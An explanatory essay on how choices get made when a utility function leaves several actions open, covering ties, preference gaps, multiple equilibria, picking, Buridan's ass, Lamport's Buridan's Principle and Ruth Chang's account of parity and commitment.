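# When a utility function leaves several actions open: are higher-order values needed to choose?

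## What it means for a utility function to leave actions open

In decision theory and economics, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. On the standard account, a rational agent takes the action whose outcome has the highest number, or the highest expected number where chance plays a part. This rule often picks out one action, but sometimes two actions score the same, or several people's choices depend on each other so that more than one combination is stable. The agent must still act, and it is not obvious how it gets from its preferences to a single action.

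Dacyn (2018) raised one version of the question in *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, posted in July 2018 on LessWrong, an internet forum that has long discussed AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want). The post disputed a premise of agent foundations, the part of alignment research that looks for a mathematical account of what an agent is. The premise is that being an agent means maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Dacyn thought this was wrong except in special cases, such as a world with only one agent, and offered the view as a strong intuition not yet compared with other people's. The argument started from a bargaining game in which people fall back on fairness to choose among many possible divisions of money. It concluded that an agent is something with "a sort of continual supply of values", enough of them to escape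 any proof that no action is the determinate answer.

A commenter objected that fairness is a higher-order value, meaning one that applies only when there are already agents whose lower-level aims conflict, and that an infinite stack of such levels might sit on top of any utility function. For example, two people who both want money might use their sense of fairness to decide how to split it. If that sense of fairness is then written into each person's utility function, the enlarged functions can also conflict, perhaps because the two disagree about what is fair, and some further value has to settle that. The result is a regress, in which each level needs another to settle it, and philosophers usually take a regress as a sign that an explanation has gone wrong.

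The reply, apparently from Dacyn, was "It is not the problem, but the solution." When asked what it solved, the same writer said that games can have several Nash equilibria (stable combinations of choices, defined below), but agents still need to act. They can do so, the writer explained, because they care about something beyond what is "strictly written into their utility function so far".

The words "so far" depart from the ordinary usage of "utility function". In the textbook sense, which Dacyn acknowledged in the post, a utility function already contains everything the agent cares about, so a value outside it is nearly a contradiction. In the reply, the utility function is more like a draft that somebody could always extend. Whether the stack is harmless depends a good deal on which sense one means.

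### Preferences, numbers and sets of best actions

A preference ordering ranks options by the relation "at least as good as". It is complete if, for any two options, the agent considers one at least as good as the other. If the agent considers each at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent between them. A utility function *u* represents the ordering if *u*(*a*) ≥ *u*(*b*) exactly when the agent considers *a* at least as good as *b*.

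When outcomes are certain, only the order of the utilities matters. The tea drinker in *zero utils why utility wants to be additive* prefers green tea to black, and would choose the same drink whether green gets 5 and black 1, or green 3.89 and black −300. The spacing between the numbers matters once the choices include gambles. Suppose the same person likes coffee exactly as much as a fair coin toss between the two teas. Then coffee has to be halfway between them, at 3 on the first scale and about −148 on the second. The two scales describe the same agent, and stretching and shifting one gives the other. Stretching and shifting can't make two equal numbers unequal, so indifference comes from the agent's preferences and doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

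With risk in the picture, the expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o*|*a*) · *u*(*o*). Maximizing then means choosing from the set

*A*\* = { *a* : EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*b*) for every available action *b* }.

If the agent has finitely many actions, this set has at least one member, but it may have more than one. The phrase "do the best action" is short for "do some action in *A*\*", and it misleads only when the set has two or more members.

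The usual justification for maximizing expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. An agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Completeness and transitivity (if *a* is at least as good as *b*, and *b* as *c*, then *a* is at least as good as *c*) make the preferences an ordering. Independence requires that mixing each of two options with a third, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. Continuity requires that if *a* is better than *b* and *b* is better than *c*, some gamble between *a* and *c* is exactly as good as *b*.

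Continuity therefore makes some indifference unavoidable. If an agent ranks three outcomes one above another, and also ranks every gamble over them, the axioms guarantee that it is indifferent between at least two of these options. Decision theorists also use indifference to measure an agent's probabilities. In the discussion under *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one commenter described how to find the probability an agent gives to some event X. The agent compares a bet that gives the better of two prizes if X happens, and the worse one if not, with gambles over the same prizes at known odds. If it likes the bet exactly as much as a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the better prize, its probability for X is 60 percent.

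The axioms do not specify how an agent should choose between actions when it is indifferent. They neither require nor forbid tossing a coin. If the two best actions are both worth 6, a lottery that selects one with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p* is worth 6*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6, the same as either action alone. So every way of randomizing between them is also a best action.

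### Ties, gaps and several equilibria

A choice is underdetermined when an agent's preferences and the theory of rational choice together permit more than one action. Dacyn's phrase "indeterminacy of what action to take" covers all such choices, but they differ in structure, so an explanation that fits one may not fit another.

One way a utility function can leave actions open is through a tie, in which two or more actions share the highest utility. The decision theory text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a tenant who cares only about a flat's size, location and monthly cost. This tenant is indifferent between two central flats of 40 square metres that each cost £500 a month. If utility is, say, the size in square metres, plus 10 for a central location, minus one fiftieth of the rent, each flat scores 40 + 10 − 10 = 40. Different flats can also tie, since one of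 50 square metres on the edge of town at the same rent scores 40 too. The distinguishing feature of a tie is that a small change breaks it. If one landlord takes £10 off the rent, that flat scores 40.2 and the tenant has a single best choice.

In a preference gap, the agent prefers neither option, but the two are not equally good either, so a small improvement to one need not make it preferred. Suppose a planner cares about both jobs and wetland but has no rate for trading one against the other. She prefers one plan to another only if it does at least as well on both counts and better on one. Plan A brings 70 jobs and saves 30 hectares of wetland, while plan B brings 30 jobs and saves 70 hectares, so she prefers neither. If plan A is improved to bring 71 jobs and still save 30 hectares, she prefers it to the original A but not to B, because B saves more wetland.

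No single utility function can produce this pattern. If *u*(A) equalled *u*(B), the improved plan, which must have a higher number than A, would also have a higher number than B, and the planner would prefer it to B. If *u*(A) and *u*(B) differed, she would already have preferred one of the original plans. Her preferences are incomplete, so she has no utility function over these plans that could leave her choice open. Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sees a difficulty of this kind in machine learning, where designers guide a system with a utility function or something equivalent. He argues that such functions run into practical and conceptual problems when a system has to pursue several independent objectives at once.

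Games can leave a choice open even when every player has a complete ordering. Ann and Ben are writing a document together, and each must choose a new or an old file format without asking the other. They can work only if the formats match, and both prefer the new one. In each cell, Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben: new format | Ben: old format |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: new format** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
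| **Ann: old format** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both players using the new format is an equilibrium, since a player who switched alone would drop from 2 to 0. Both using the old format is also an equilibrium, since a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. Both equilibria are strict, meaning that a player who switches alone does worse rather than equally well.

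Changing one entry in the table shows the difference that strictness makes. Suppose Ann gets 2 when she uses the old format and Ben the new one, perhaps because she owns a converter. Both using the new format is still a Nash equilibrium, because Ann gains nothing by switching. But it is no longer strict, because she loses nothing either, and if she knows that Ben will use the new format, her two actions are tied. In the original table, exactly one action is best for her once she knows what Ben will do. Her difficulty there is that she does not know, and his choice depends in turn on what he expects her to do. Equilibrium selection is the problem of saying which of several equilibria players will or should reach.

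### Many equilibria are not many Pareto optimal outcomes

Dacyn's post describes the indeterminacy in terms of games with many Pareto optimal outcomes and no clear way to choose between them. Multiple Nash equilibria appear only in the later reply, which defends the infinite stack. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other available outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. This test compares whole outcomes, whereas the test for a Nash equilibrium is whether any player could gain by changing only their own action.

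An equilibrium need not be Pareto optimal. Ann and Ben's game has two strict equilibria but only one Pareto optimal outcome, in which both use the new format. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Dacyn also discussed, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. That is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal, since both players would be better off if both cooperated.

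A game can have three Pareto optimal outcomes even when the ordinary rule of maximizing one's own payoff leaves neither player a choice. Another game can have only one Pareto optimal outcome and still leave both players unsure what to do. An argument that values such as fairness select among Pareto optimal outcomes therefore does not automatically show that they select among equilibria. Dacyn moved from one claim to the other in the reply without comment.

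### What might settle the choice

Dacyn suggests using a further value to choose. The simplest kind is a secondary preference, a ranking that the agent consults only when the primary one is tied. This is called a lexicographic order, because words in a dictionary are likewise ordered by their second letters only when their first letters match. The tenant with two flats at 40 might take the one on the higher floor. Fairness is more complex because it applies only when there are other people with conflicting aims, while someone alone on an island could have a secondary preference about floors.

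Another commenter under the post asked whether Alice and Bob's ability to model each other also plays a role in the outcome of their game. In Ann's case, a belief about Ben and the payoffs in the table are enough to choose, without any further value. If she gives probability *p* to Ben's using the new format, the new format is worth 2*p* to her and the old one 1 − *p*, so the new one is better whenever *p* is above one third. (At exactly one third she is indifferent. If both choose at random and use the new format one time in three, neither can gain by changing, which makes a third equilibrium. It is not strict, and it is worth only 2/3 to each of them.) Dacyn granted that modelling matters and replied that the players' *inability* to model each other matters too, and "this is where non-utility values come in".

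A commenter under *What are we assuming about utility functions?* pointed out that Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities in a gamble as given, whereas on Bayesian accounts the agent has to work them out. Nobody gives Ann a probability for what Ben will do, so she has to form her own. She might try to deduce one by reasoning about his reasoning, but *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* describes how demanding this is. Among other things, all players must be perfectly rational and start from the same prior beliefs, and all of this must be common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on). Even players who met those requirements could be at either of the strict equilibria in the table, since using the old format is perfectly rational for someone who is sure that the other will use it.

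A shared convention could settle the choice. If everyone in Ann's office has always used the old format, she can expect Ben to use it and he can expect the same of her, even though both would prefer the new one. According to *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, social norms often emerge without anyone reasoning their way to them. Where there is no history, people may still converge on a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them, whether or not it has a higher payoff.

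The remaining candidate is picking, which means taking one of several options without a reason for taking it rather than the others. The tenant picks by signing for whichever flat the agent happened to show first. Picking also came up in the 2018 thread, after a critic said that the bargaining game is hard because each player's strategy depends on the other's, without end. Dacyn answered that a strategy does not have to depend on anything, that "you can literally just do something", and that people do this in real life. Taken at face value, this answer differs from a continual supply of values, since someone who just does something has not consulted a further value.

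## One agent between two equal options

A hungry donkey stands exactly midway between two identical bales of hay. It has no reason to go to one rather than the other, so it starves. Philosophers call this the problem of Buridan's ass, after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan, although he never wrote about the donkey. He held that when two courses of action look equally good, the will can only suspend judgement until circumstances change, and later writers used the donkey to mock him. Long before Buridan, Aristotle mentioned a man who is as hungry as he is thirsty and is stuck between food and drink. Around 1100, the Persian philosopher al-Ghazali argued that someone could take one of two equally good dates, because people have a capacity to tell similar things apart. Leibniz later held that a person whose inclinations were perfectly balanced could not choose, but that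 perceptions too faint to notice always tip the balance.

The donkey is alone, so there is no conflict of aims for fairness to settle and no other player to form beliefs about. If each bale is worth 10 to it and starving is worth 0, going left and going right are both best actions, and maximizing utility rules out starving. Paralysis follows only if we add the principle that an agent may not take an option without a reason to prefer it to every alternative. Weintraub (2012), in *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?*, argues that an agent can choose even when no option is better than the others, and that choosing without a sufficient reason is perfectly reasonable. The second claim is hard to reject, since an agent that followed the principle would accept 0 instead of 10 to avoid being arbitrary.

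Two options can differ and still be exactly tied, because a difference breaks a tie only if the agent cares about it. Two tins of the same soup have different places on the shelf and different scratches on their labels, but a shopper who just wants soup is indifferent between them. *Why Be Random?*, a philosophical paper on randomized choice, mentions the opposing view that such ties are extremely rare or even inconceivable, because there will always be some difference between the options.

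### Choosing and picking

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser gave this kind of decision its usual name, picking, in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). An agent picks when its preferences don't distinguish the options. Choosing means that the agent's taking one option is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", a definition that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*. Most shopping involves both. Someone who prefers tomato soup to leek chooses tomato, then picks one of the tomato tins.

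In *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2014), Stone describes four things an agent can do when the reasons it knows of "fail to single out a determinate option": pick, randomize, defer or judge. He thinks each may be appropriate in different circumstances. The tenant with two equally good flats could sign for either one, toss a coin, let a friend decide, or go by a feeling about one of them that she can't put into words.

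Judging is the hardest of these to separate from acting on a reason. Stone cites an article on judges' hunches and another on chicken sexing, in which skilled workers sort chicks by sex, often without being able to explain how they tell. If the tenant's feeling comes from a faint smell of damp, the flats were never tied, because she had a reason to avoid one of them even though she could not say what it was. If the feeling comes from nothing she cares about, it is hard to see how judging differs from picking.

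The shopper has a reason to take the left-hand tin, in the sense that taking it is better than going home without soup. But the same reason applies equally to the right-hand tin, so it can't explain why she took the left one. It is a reason to pick a tin, but to have chosen between them she would need a reason to take the left one *rather than* the right one.

### What a coin toss leaves undecided

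Tossing a coin between two equal options still involves picking, because someone has to decide which side stands for which option. Suppose a walker lost in a forest reaches a fork and has no idea which path leads out. Before a coin can help her, she has to settle whether heads means left or right, and she has no more reason to match heads with left than with right. She could toss a second coin to settle this, but then she would have to decide what the second coin's sides mean. Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, refers to Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser on this point and concludes that at some stage somebody has to pick.

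A coin toss can't be what makes it possible to act in a tie, because the walker must first assign heads to one of the paths, and she has no reason to assign it to one rather than the other. If she can make that choice without a reason, she can also choose a path without one, and if she can't, she can't use the coin.

The toss also depends on an earlier decision to use a coin. Elster takes this point from Thomas Gataker, an English clergyman who published a book about lots in 1619. Gataker saw that someone who draws lots is intentionally handing the decision to a mechanism that has no intentions. If every decision about how to decide required an earlier one, there would be a regress, but the walker can end it by picking at any point.

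*Why Be Random?* reports that several authors think ties give an agent a reason to want a randomizing device. It adds that, in decision theory, any way of breaking the tie will do, random or not. If the walker cares only about getting out of the forest, tossing a coin is no better for her than just walking, and slightly worse if she has to look for a coin.

### Caring about how the decision comes about

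The coin has an advantage when the agent also cares about how the choice is made. Elster's examples include hospital administrators who use a lottery to allocate kidneys for transplantation. Suppose an administrator has one kidney and two patients with equal need, prospects and time on the waiting list. She has a strong reason to give the kidney to one of them, because otherwise it goes to waste, but no reason to prefer either patient. She could simply pick, but she may think that each patient is entitled to an equal chance and that her picking does not provide one, since she may have biases she doesn't know about.

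Her utilities might then be as follows, with 0 if the kidney goes to waste.

| | Patient A gets the kidney | Patient B gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|
| **By a fair lottery** | 10 | 10 |
| **By the administrator's pick** | 8 | 8 |

Only the rows differ, not the columns, and fairness accounts for the difference. Fairness counts as a higher-order value here because it applies only once two patients both want the kidney. It gives the administrator a reason to hold a lottery, which then determines who gets the kidney. Her values never rank one patient above the other, and if they did, the lottery would be hard to justify.

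She still has to match heads with one of the patients. If the coin is fair, this is harmless because each patient has a one-half chance either way. If it lands heads 60 percent of the time, the patient she matches with heads has the better chance, so a hidden bias could return when she assigns heads. Elster discusses a similar problem with what he calls natural lotteries, in which people let an outside event decide. In one of Gataker's examples, two travellers who disagree about the road follow the next bird that crosses their path. Because one party may be better at predicting the event, Elster suggests that one person propose it and the other match its outcomes with the options.

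A case about a school class shows that people who want a fair method care about how its result is produced. A teacher has enough of some good for ten of twenty pupils. The teacher goes down the alphabetical list with a patternless sequence of ten ones and ten zeros, giving the good to each pupil who gets a one. Elster says that the pupils might well suspect favouritism if the sequence had not been chosen at random. They could accept even strictly alternating ones and zeros if they were satisfied that an unbiased machine had produced them at random.

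Values about method can also count against a lottery. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) ran several experiments on dilemmas where people agree that no decisive argument favours either alternative. Participants still strongly opposed using a coin toss, and found it particularly inappropriate in matters of life and death. Elster thinks people are reluctant to admit that reasons can't settle a choice, and that they prefer "the rituals of reason". A hospital committee with this attitude might discuss the two patients until some small difference came to seem important. The preference for discussion over a lottery is about method, and doesn't by itself favour either patient.

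### Why no donkey can be sure of deciding in time

Even if the donkey is willing to pick either bale, it still has to reach one before it starves. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) showed that no mechanism can guarantee this if the world is continuous in a certain sense. More generally, if a discrete decision, meaning one with separate outcomes such as left and right, depends on an input that can vary continuously, then no fixed length of time is always enough to make it.

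To prove this, let the left bale be at 0 and the right bale at 1, and let the donkey start at some point *x* on the line between them. Let *f*(*x*) be the donkey's position at a fixed deadline *T*. Assume for simplicity that a donkey that reaches a bale stays there. Then *f*(0) = 0 and *f*(1) = 1, because a donkey that starts at a bale is still there at the deadline.

The important assumption is that *f* is continuous, which roughly means that a small enough change in where the donkey starts makes only a small change in where it is at the deadline. A continuous function that equals 0 at one end and 1 at the other must take every value in between, so from some starting point the donkey is at ½ at the deadline. Starting points very near that one also lead to positions near ½, so a whole interval of starting points leaves the donkey between the bales. It can't have eaten, because it would have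 stayed at any bale it reached. The argument works for every *T*, including one long enough for the donkey to starve.

A made-up rule of motion shows how large this interval might be. Suppose the donkey moves towards the nearer bale so that its distance from the midpoint doubles every second. If it starts at a distance of 1/8 from the midpoint, it is at 1/4 after one second and reaches a bale, at 1/2, after two. A donkey that starts at distance *d* needs log₂(1/(2*d*)) seconds, which grows without limit as *d* shrinks. The starting points from which it misses a deadline of *T* seconds form an interval of width 2<sup>−*T*</sup> around the midpoint. If the donkey starts at a random point on the line, the chance that it is still undecided is never zero but soon becomes negligible, falling to about one in a thousand after ten seconds and about one in a billion after thirty.

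Lamport gives the same explanation for why nobody finds starved donkeys in fields. The donkey would have to be in just the right spot, and the probability of that is infinitesimal. In his notes on *Buridan's Principle*, he remarks that philosophers discussed the problem for centuries and apparently never thought of this explanation. He takes the danger more seriously when the deadline is a few seconds away. A driver who has stopped at an unguarded railway crossing must decide whether to cross before the train arrives. If he gets there early enough, he crosses, and if he gets there after the train has arrived, he waits. By continuity, some range of arrival times in between leaves the car on the track when the train comes. In practice, the driver would start to cross, hesitate, brake and start again. Lamport says that nobody knows whether such accidents happen once a year or once in an eon,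 because investigators have never looked for them.

### Two escapes that fail

People who hear the argument often suggest that the donkey go left by default if it can't decide. Suppose it adopts this rule and the rule works at the midpoint, so that *f*(½) = 0. A donkey that starts at 0.9 is nearer the right-hand bale and still goes there, so *f*(0.9) = 1. But then *f* climbs from 0 to 1 between ½ and 0.9, and by the same proof, some starting points in that range leave the donkey unable to reach either bale in time, because it can't decide whether the default applies.

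Lamport's notes mention a political version of the same mistake. A newspaper article in 2008 proposed a coin toss for very close elections, to avoid lawsuits over the exact count. If the law called for a toss whenever the margin was below a hundred votes, the parties could go to court over whether it was 99 or 101. (Lamport grants that counting votes is not strictly an instance of his principle.)

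Random noise, another suggested solution, would prevent deliberate starvation but not accidental starvation. Nobody could place a donkey precisely enough to starve it on purpose, because the noise would push it off the point of balance, as tiny vibrations knock a ball off a knife edge. But when a ball lands on the edge at random, the vibrations are as likely to keep it from falling as to make it fall. In classical physics, noise is only motion that nobody has measured. For any particular series of jolts, the donkey's final position is still a continuous function of its starting point, so some starting points lead to starvation, though perhaps not the same ones as without noise.

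A donkey could escape the problem by ignoring its position. If it always goes to the left-hand bale, *f*(1) is no longer 1 and the proof no longer applies. But the donkey would then walk away from the right-hand bale even when standing next to it. Lamport makes the corresponding point about drivers, who can't be expected to wait at a crossing when the train is an hour away. One can also avoid the problem by dropping the deadline, or by allowing choices that aren't discrete, as when a customer who can't decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream has half of each.

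Computer engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. A device such as a keyboard signals that it needs attention by setting a flag, which the processor checks at every instruction. In a circuit where 0 volts represents 0 and 5 volts represents 1, a check made while the flag is changing may find 2.5 volts, which some parts of the machine may read as 0 and others as 1. It makes little difference whether the processor responds now or one instruction later, but it has to do one or the other. The usual remedy is to allow a little more time, for example by using the check to decide whether to respond after the third instruction from now instead of after the current one. In a well-designed circuit, the probability of still being undecided falls exponentially with time, as in the donkey example, so a short delay makes the chance of failure negligible.

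The principle depends on the assumption of continuity. Physicists have generally required their theories to be continuous, but Lamport concedes that quantum mechanics is a less clear case, because some of its measurements yield only separate values, such as an electron's spin, which is either up or down. He analyses a device that would read a flag by sending an electron past it and measuring the spin, and finds that it can also fail to decide by a deadline. Getting an answer in time requires confining the electron to a limited region at the start. By the uncertainty principle, its speed then has no upper limit, and there is a small chance that it flies between the two detectors and hits neither. Lamport says that he has no general argument beyond this example. Nor could an experiment show that a decision takes unbounded time, since a circuit that is stuck for a week might always decide within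 a year. He draws the weaker practical lesson that a decision can occasionally take far longer than usual. With a clever test, engineers can make a circuit that normally decides within a microsecond take milliseconds to decide.

### Breaking the symmetry does not remove the delay

In the traditional puzzle, a donkey stands between identical bales at positions 0 and 1. Let *f*(*x*) be its position at some later time if it starts at *x*, and suppose it works by fixed laws that treat left and right alike. Then swapping its starting point for the mirror image also mirrors its later position, so *f*(1 − *x*) = 1 − *f*(*x*). Putting *x* = ½ gives *f*(½) = ½ for every later time, so a donkey that starts at the exact midpoint stays there for ever. Any small asymmetry in the animal, such as a habit of setting off with the left foot, can move it off the midpoint, and so can a secondary preference for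 bales on the left.

Lamport's proof applies even when the two options aren't symmetric. Crossing in front of a train and waiting for it are not alike in any relevant way, and the driver may have firm and complete preferences about when to do each. The difficulty comes from having to choose between two actions by a deadline, based on a continuous quantity. A bias to the left moves the difficult point along the line but doesn't remove it.

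Further values can settle an underdetermined choice in theory without ensuring that the agent can make it in time. Suppose the donkey follows the rule "go to the nearer bale, and if they are equally near, go left". Every starting point now has exactly one best action. But the rule sends the donkey left from 0.5 and right from 0.5000001, and no continuous mechanism can make that jump reliably by a deadline. Adding more values would not fix this, though more time or faster reactions would help.

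### What the donkey needs in order to eat

Dacyn's 2018 post made an exception for worlds with only one agent, so the donkey is not a counterexample to the post. But it does count against the later argument that further values must exist because an agent has to act. The donkey has to act too, and any mechanism that moves it to one bale or the other is enough, such as a stronger left leg. Dacyn also remarked that one can "literally just do something".

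Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, argue that a tie demands more than this. They claim that when an agent has equal reasons for two options, the ability to create a "voluntarist reason" (roughly, a reason that comes from the agent's own will) is a hallmark of agency, and that the tie-breaking mechanisms of current AI systems lack it. People may sometimes commit themselves to an option in this way and then care about it more. But an agent that can create a reason for the left-hand bale could equally create one for the right-hand bale, and its existing reasons don't favour creating one over the other. It still has to pick which reason to create, much as the walker has to pick what heads will mean.

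A defender of further values could reply that whatever sends the donkey left is a value, even the stronger leg. The claim that values settle every choice would then be true by definition, and we would learn nothing about agents from it. A simple test also distinguishes a secondary preference from a pick. Suppose the letting agent mixes up the paperwork, and the tenant gets the other flat at the same rent. If changing the contract takes no money or effort, she will want the first flat back if she chose it for its higher floor, but she has no reason to ask for it if she merely picked it.

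## One agent between options that are neither ranked nor equal

A graduate has to choose between a career in law and one in philosophy. Law would make her financially secure, philosophy would give her work that excites her, and after months of thought she prefers neither. If the careers were tied, like the two bales of hay, a slightly higher salary would decide it. But when the law firm adds $500 a year to its offer, she still has no preference between law and philosophy, although she prefers the better-paid law job to the original one.

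In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang calls the reasoning behind this case the small-improvement argument. The graduate judges that the law career (A) is neither better nor worse than philosophy (B), that the law career with the raise (A+) is better than A, and that A+ is not better than B. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts the third judgement. So A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

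All three judgements have to be about how good a career would be for her. Otherwise the argument could rely on a change of standard, for example by adding a beach holiday to one offer when holidays had no bearing on the original comparison. People who think any two options are either ranked or tied will reject the third judgement and say that the raise must make that career better than the other, even if she can't feel the difference. Chang cites experiments by Messerli and Reuter which suggest that people do make such judgements.

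### Why one utility function is not enough

A single utility function can't represent the graduate's preferences, or the planner's about jobs and wetland, because any two of its values are either ranked or equal. It can match every preference the graduate has, for example by giving law 5, the better-paid law job 6 and philosophy 7. But these numbers also rank philosophy above both law jobs, so if she maximized this function, she would be acting on a preference she doesn't have.

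A set of utility functions does better. Suppose law scores 8 for security and 4 for excitement, while philosophy scores 4 for security and 8 for excitement. The raise increases law's security score to 8.5. The graduate thinks security should count for between 40 and 60 percent of the total, but has no more exact view.

| | Security counts for 40% | Security counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | 5.6 | 6.4 |
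| **Law with the raise** | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| **Philosophy** | 6.4 | 5.6 |

She prefers one career to another if it scores higher in both columns. The raise increases law's scores in both columns, but neither version of law beats philosophy in both. Law would beat philosophy in both if its security score rose above 10.

Gaps also behave differently from ties when chance is involved. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* describes Mira, who collects both things. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks. She also has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Suppose a fair coin decides which trade she makes. On average she gains one marble and one matchstick, so it seems that she should prefer the toss to keeping what she has. Yet she doesn't prefer either possible result to keeping what she has,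 and she doesn't enjoy gambling for its own sake.

The weightings give a reason to prefer the toss. If matchsticks count for 25 percent on one weighting and 75 percent on another, each trade is worth −0.5 on one and 2.5 on the other, while the toss is worth 1 on both. Randomizing between tied options, by contrast, never adds value. Lederman finds it bizarre for someone like Mira to prefer the toss. But he shows that if she doesn't, she violates the independence axiom, given a modest assumption about gambles in which only one of the two goods varies. He develops a theory that gives up independence, and also asks whether the puzzle shows that rational preferences have to be complete.

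### Parity

The small-improvement argument shows only how the two careers are not related. Chang proposes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. She explains it in terms of the difference in value between two options. If one option is better, the difference is more than zero and favours that option. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference is more than zero but favours neither.

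She thinks this can happen when options are very different in kind but close in overall value. A bowl of lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie give quite different pleasures, and neither has to be greater. But a thimbleful of sorbet is clearly worse than a generous slice of pie, so a difference in kind doesn't prevent comparison.

Parity is not transitive. The law job is on a par with the philosophy job, and the philosophy job is on a par with the better-paid law job, yet the better-paid law job is better than the original one. Chang also assigns a different response to each relation between options.

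| How the options relate | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| One is better | Chooses it for its greater merits |
| Equally good | Picks either, as a rational agent |
| On a par | Commits to one, or drifts into one |
| Incomparable | "Plumps" for one, outside rational agency |

### Three other explanations

The graduate may just not know which career is better. If so, the careers are ranked, and more information would settle the choice. Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems impossible. If you are choosing between sorbet and pie by which tastes better to you right now, you are the authority on the answer. You might find neither tastier, then add whipped cream to the pie and find it improved, but still not tastier than the sorbet.

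Nobody has that kind of authority over how a career will turn out. For such choices, Chang argues that practical certainty is enough. Someone on her way to work can be so sure she turned off the kitchen lights that going back would be irrational, and the graduate might be equally sure that neither career is better. In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (2012), Chang adds that if the relevant facts were always out of reach, agonizing would be pointless and we might as well toss a coin. She calls her grounds there "by no means conclusive". The dessert example shows that a gap can exist without ignorance, but the graduate has to predict decades of her life, so ignorance probably plays some part in her difficulty.

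A second rival holds that the careers are incomparable, meaning that no positive value relation holds between them. Chang objects that people sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one side of a hard choice, and it is unclear how they could do so if the options can't be compared. Joseph Raz, the best-known defender of incomparability, says that wanting a pear can make it rational to take the pear rather than an incomparable banana. Chang answers that if the want mattered to the original comparison, Raz counts it twice, and if it didn't, he has changed the question. She also thinks that choosing between incomparable options would fall outside rational agency, as in Sartre's story of the young man who must join the Free French or stay with his mother. On Sartre's view, the man has no reasons before he chooses. Raz can resist both points, since he holds that a choice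 is justified as long as no alternative is better. On that view, the graduate can rationally choose either career without any fourth relation.

According to the third rival, it is indeterminate which career is better, much as it can be indeterminate whether a swatch of paint is red. The two columns in the career table would then be two ways of making "better career" precise. Chang mostly sets this account aside, though she names several philosophers who take it more seriously. She objects that if it is indeterminate what you should do, you may always settle the matter arbitrarily, so the choice would no longer be hard.

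Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, shows that indeterminacy doesn't make every way of settling the matter acceptable. In one of his examples, it is indeterminate whether the person who will receive a payment is Alice herself, and she doesn't care how large the payment is if it goes to someone else. It would be absurd for her to choose $1 over $20,000, because the larger sum is better on one way of making things precise and no worse on the other. This doesn't help the graduate choose, since each career is best in one column.

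Bales also develops a rule that adds up an option's value across all the ways of making the utilities precise. In the career table, law and philosophy both total 12, and law with the raise totals 12.5. The rule would therefore replace the gap between law and philosophy with a tie, which the raise would break in favor of law. That gives the graduate an answer, but only by using a single utility function, which the small-improvement argument was meant to rule out.

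### Creating a reason by committing

On the usual view, a rational agent recognizes reasons and responds to them. Chang calls law's security and philosophy's excitement given reasons because they don't depend on the graduate's will. When given reasons leave the options on a par, Chang thinks the agent can create another reason by putting her will behind a feature of one option. If the graduate commits to intellectual excitement, the fact that philosophy offers it becomes a reason for her in a second way, with her own will as its source. She may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Someone else in her position could commit to security and so have most reason to become a lawyer.

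In *Grounding practical normativity* (2013), Chang compares creating a reason by willing it to naming a child. Parents make Winston their son's name by giving it to him, rather than by discovering that it is his name. On her view, willing can make something a reason only within the limits that given reasons set, so nobody can will themselves a reason to commit murder. She grants in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that such powers seem mysterious. Her view is also in some tension with her reply to Raz, since the graduate's excitement now counts twice. Chang would say that it counts as two reasons because it has two sources, but someone who doubts that the will can be a source of reasons will see the same double counting she objected to in the pear case.

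This is perhaps the closest philosophical theory to Dacyn's claim that an agent has a continual supply of values. In both, an agent whose existing reasons don't settle what to do brings in something further. Chang's paper appeared a year before Dacyn's post and doesn't make this comparison. Dacyn made an exception for worlds with only one agent, whereas Chang's graduate needs nobody else. Dacyn also argued that agents must have further values because they have to act. But according to Chang, the graduate can act without any new reason coming into existence. She can rationally drift into law because it is the easiest path or will please her parents, without putting her will behind either consideration.

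### Is committing a kind of picking?

If the graduate had more reason to commit to excitement than to security, that reason would already have counted in the comparison. So it seems she must pick which reason to create, just as the donkey would.

Chang answers that committing differs from picking. Picking is the right response when options are equally good, and it doesn't change the agent's reasons. She says it would be irrational to toss a coin between two careers that are on a par. By committing, the graduate changes what she has most reason to do and helps to make herself a particular kind of person. Chang also thinks that the demand for a prior reason assumes that agents only ever discover reasons, a view she rejects. She compares willing something to be a reason with stipulating what a word means, an act that makes sense only if it can succeed.

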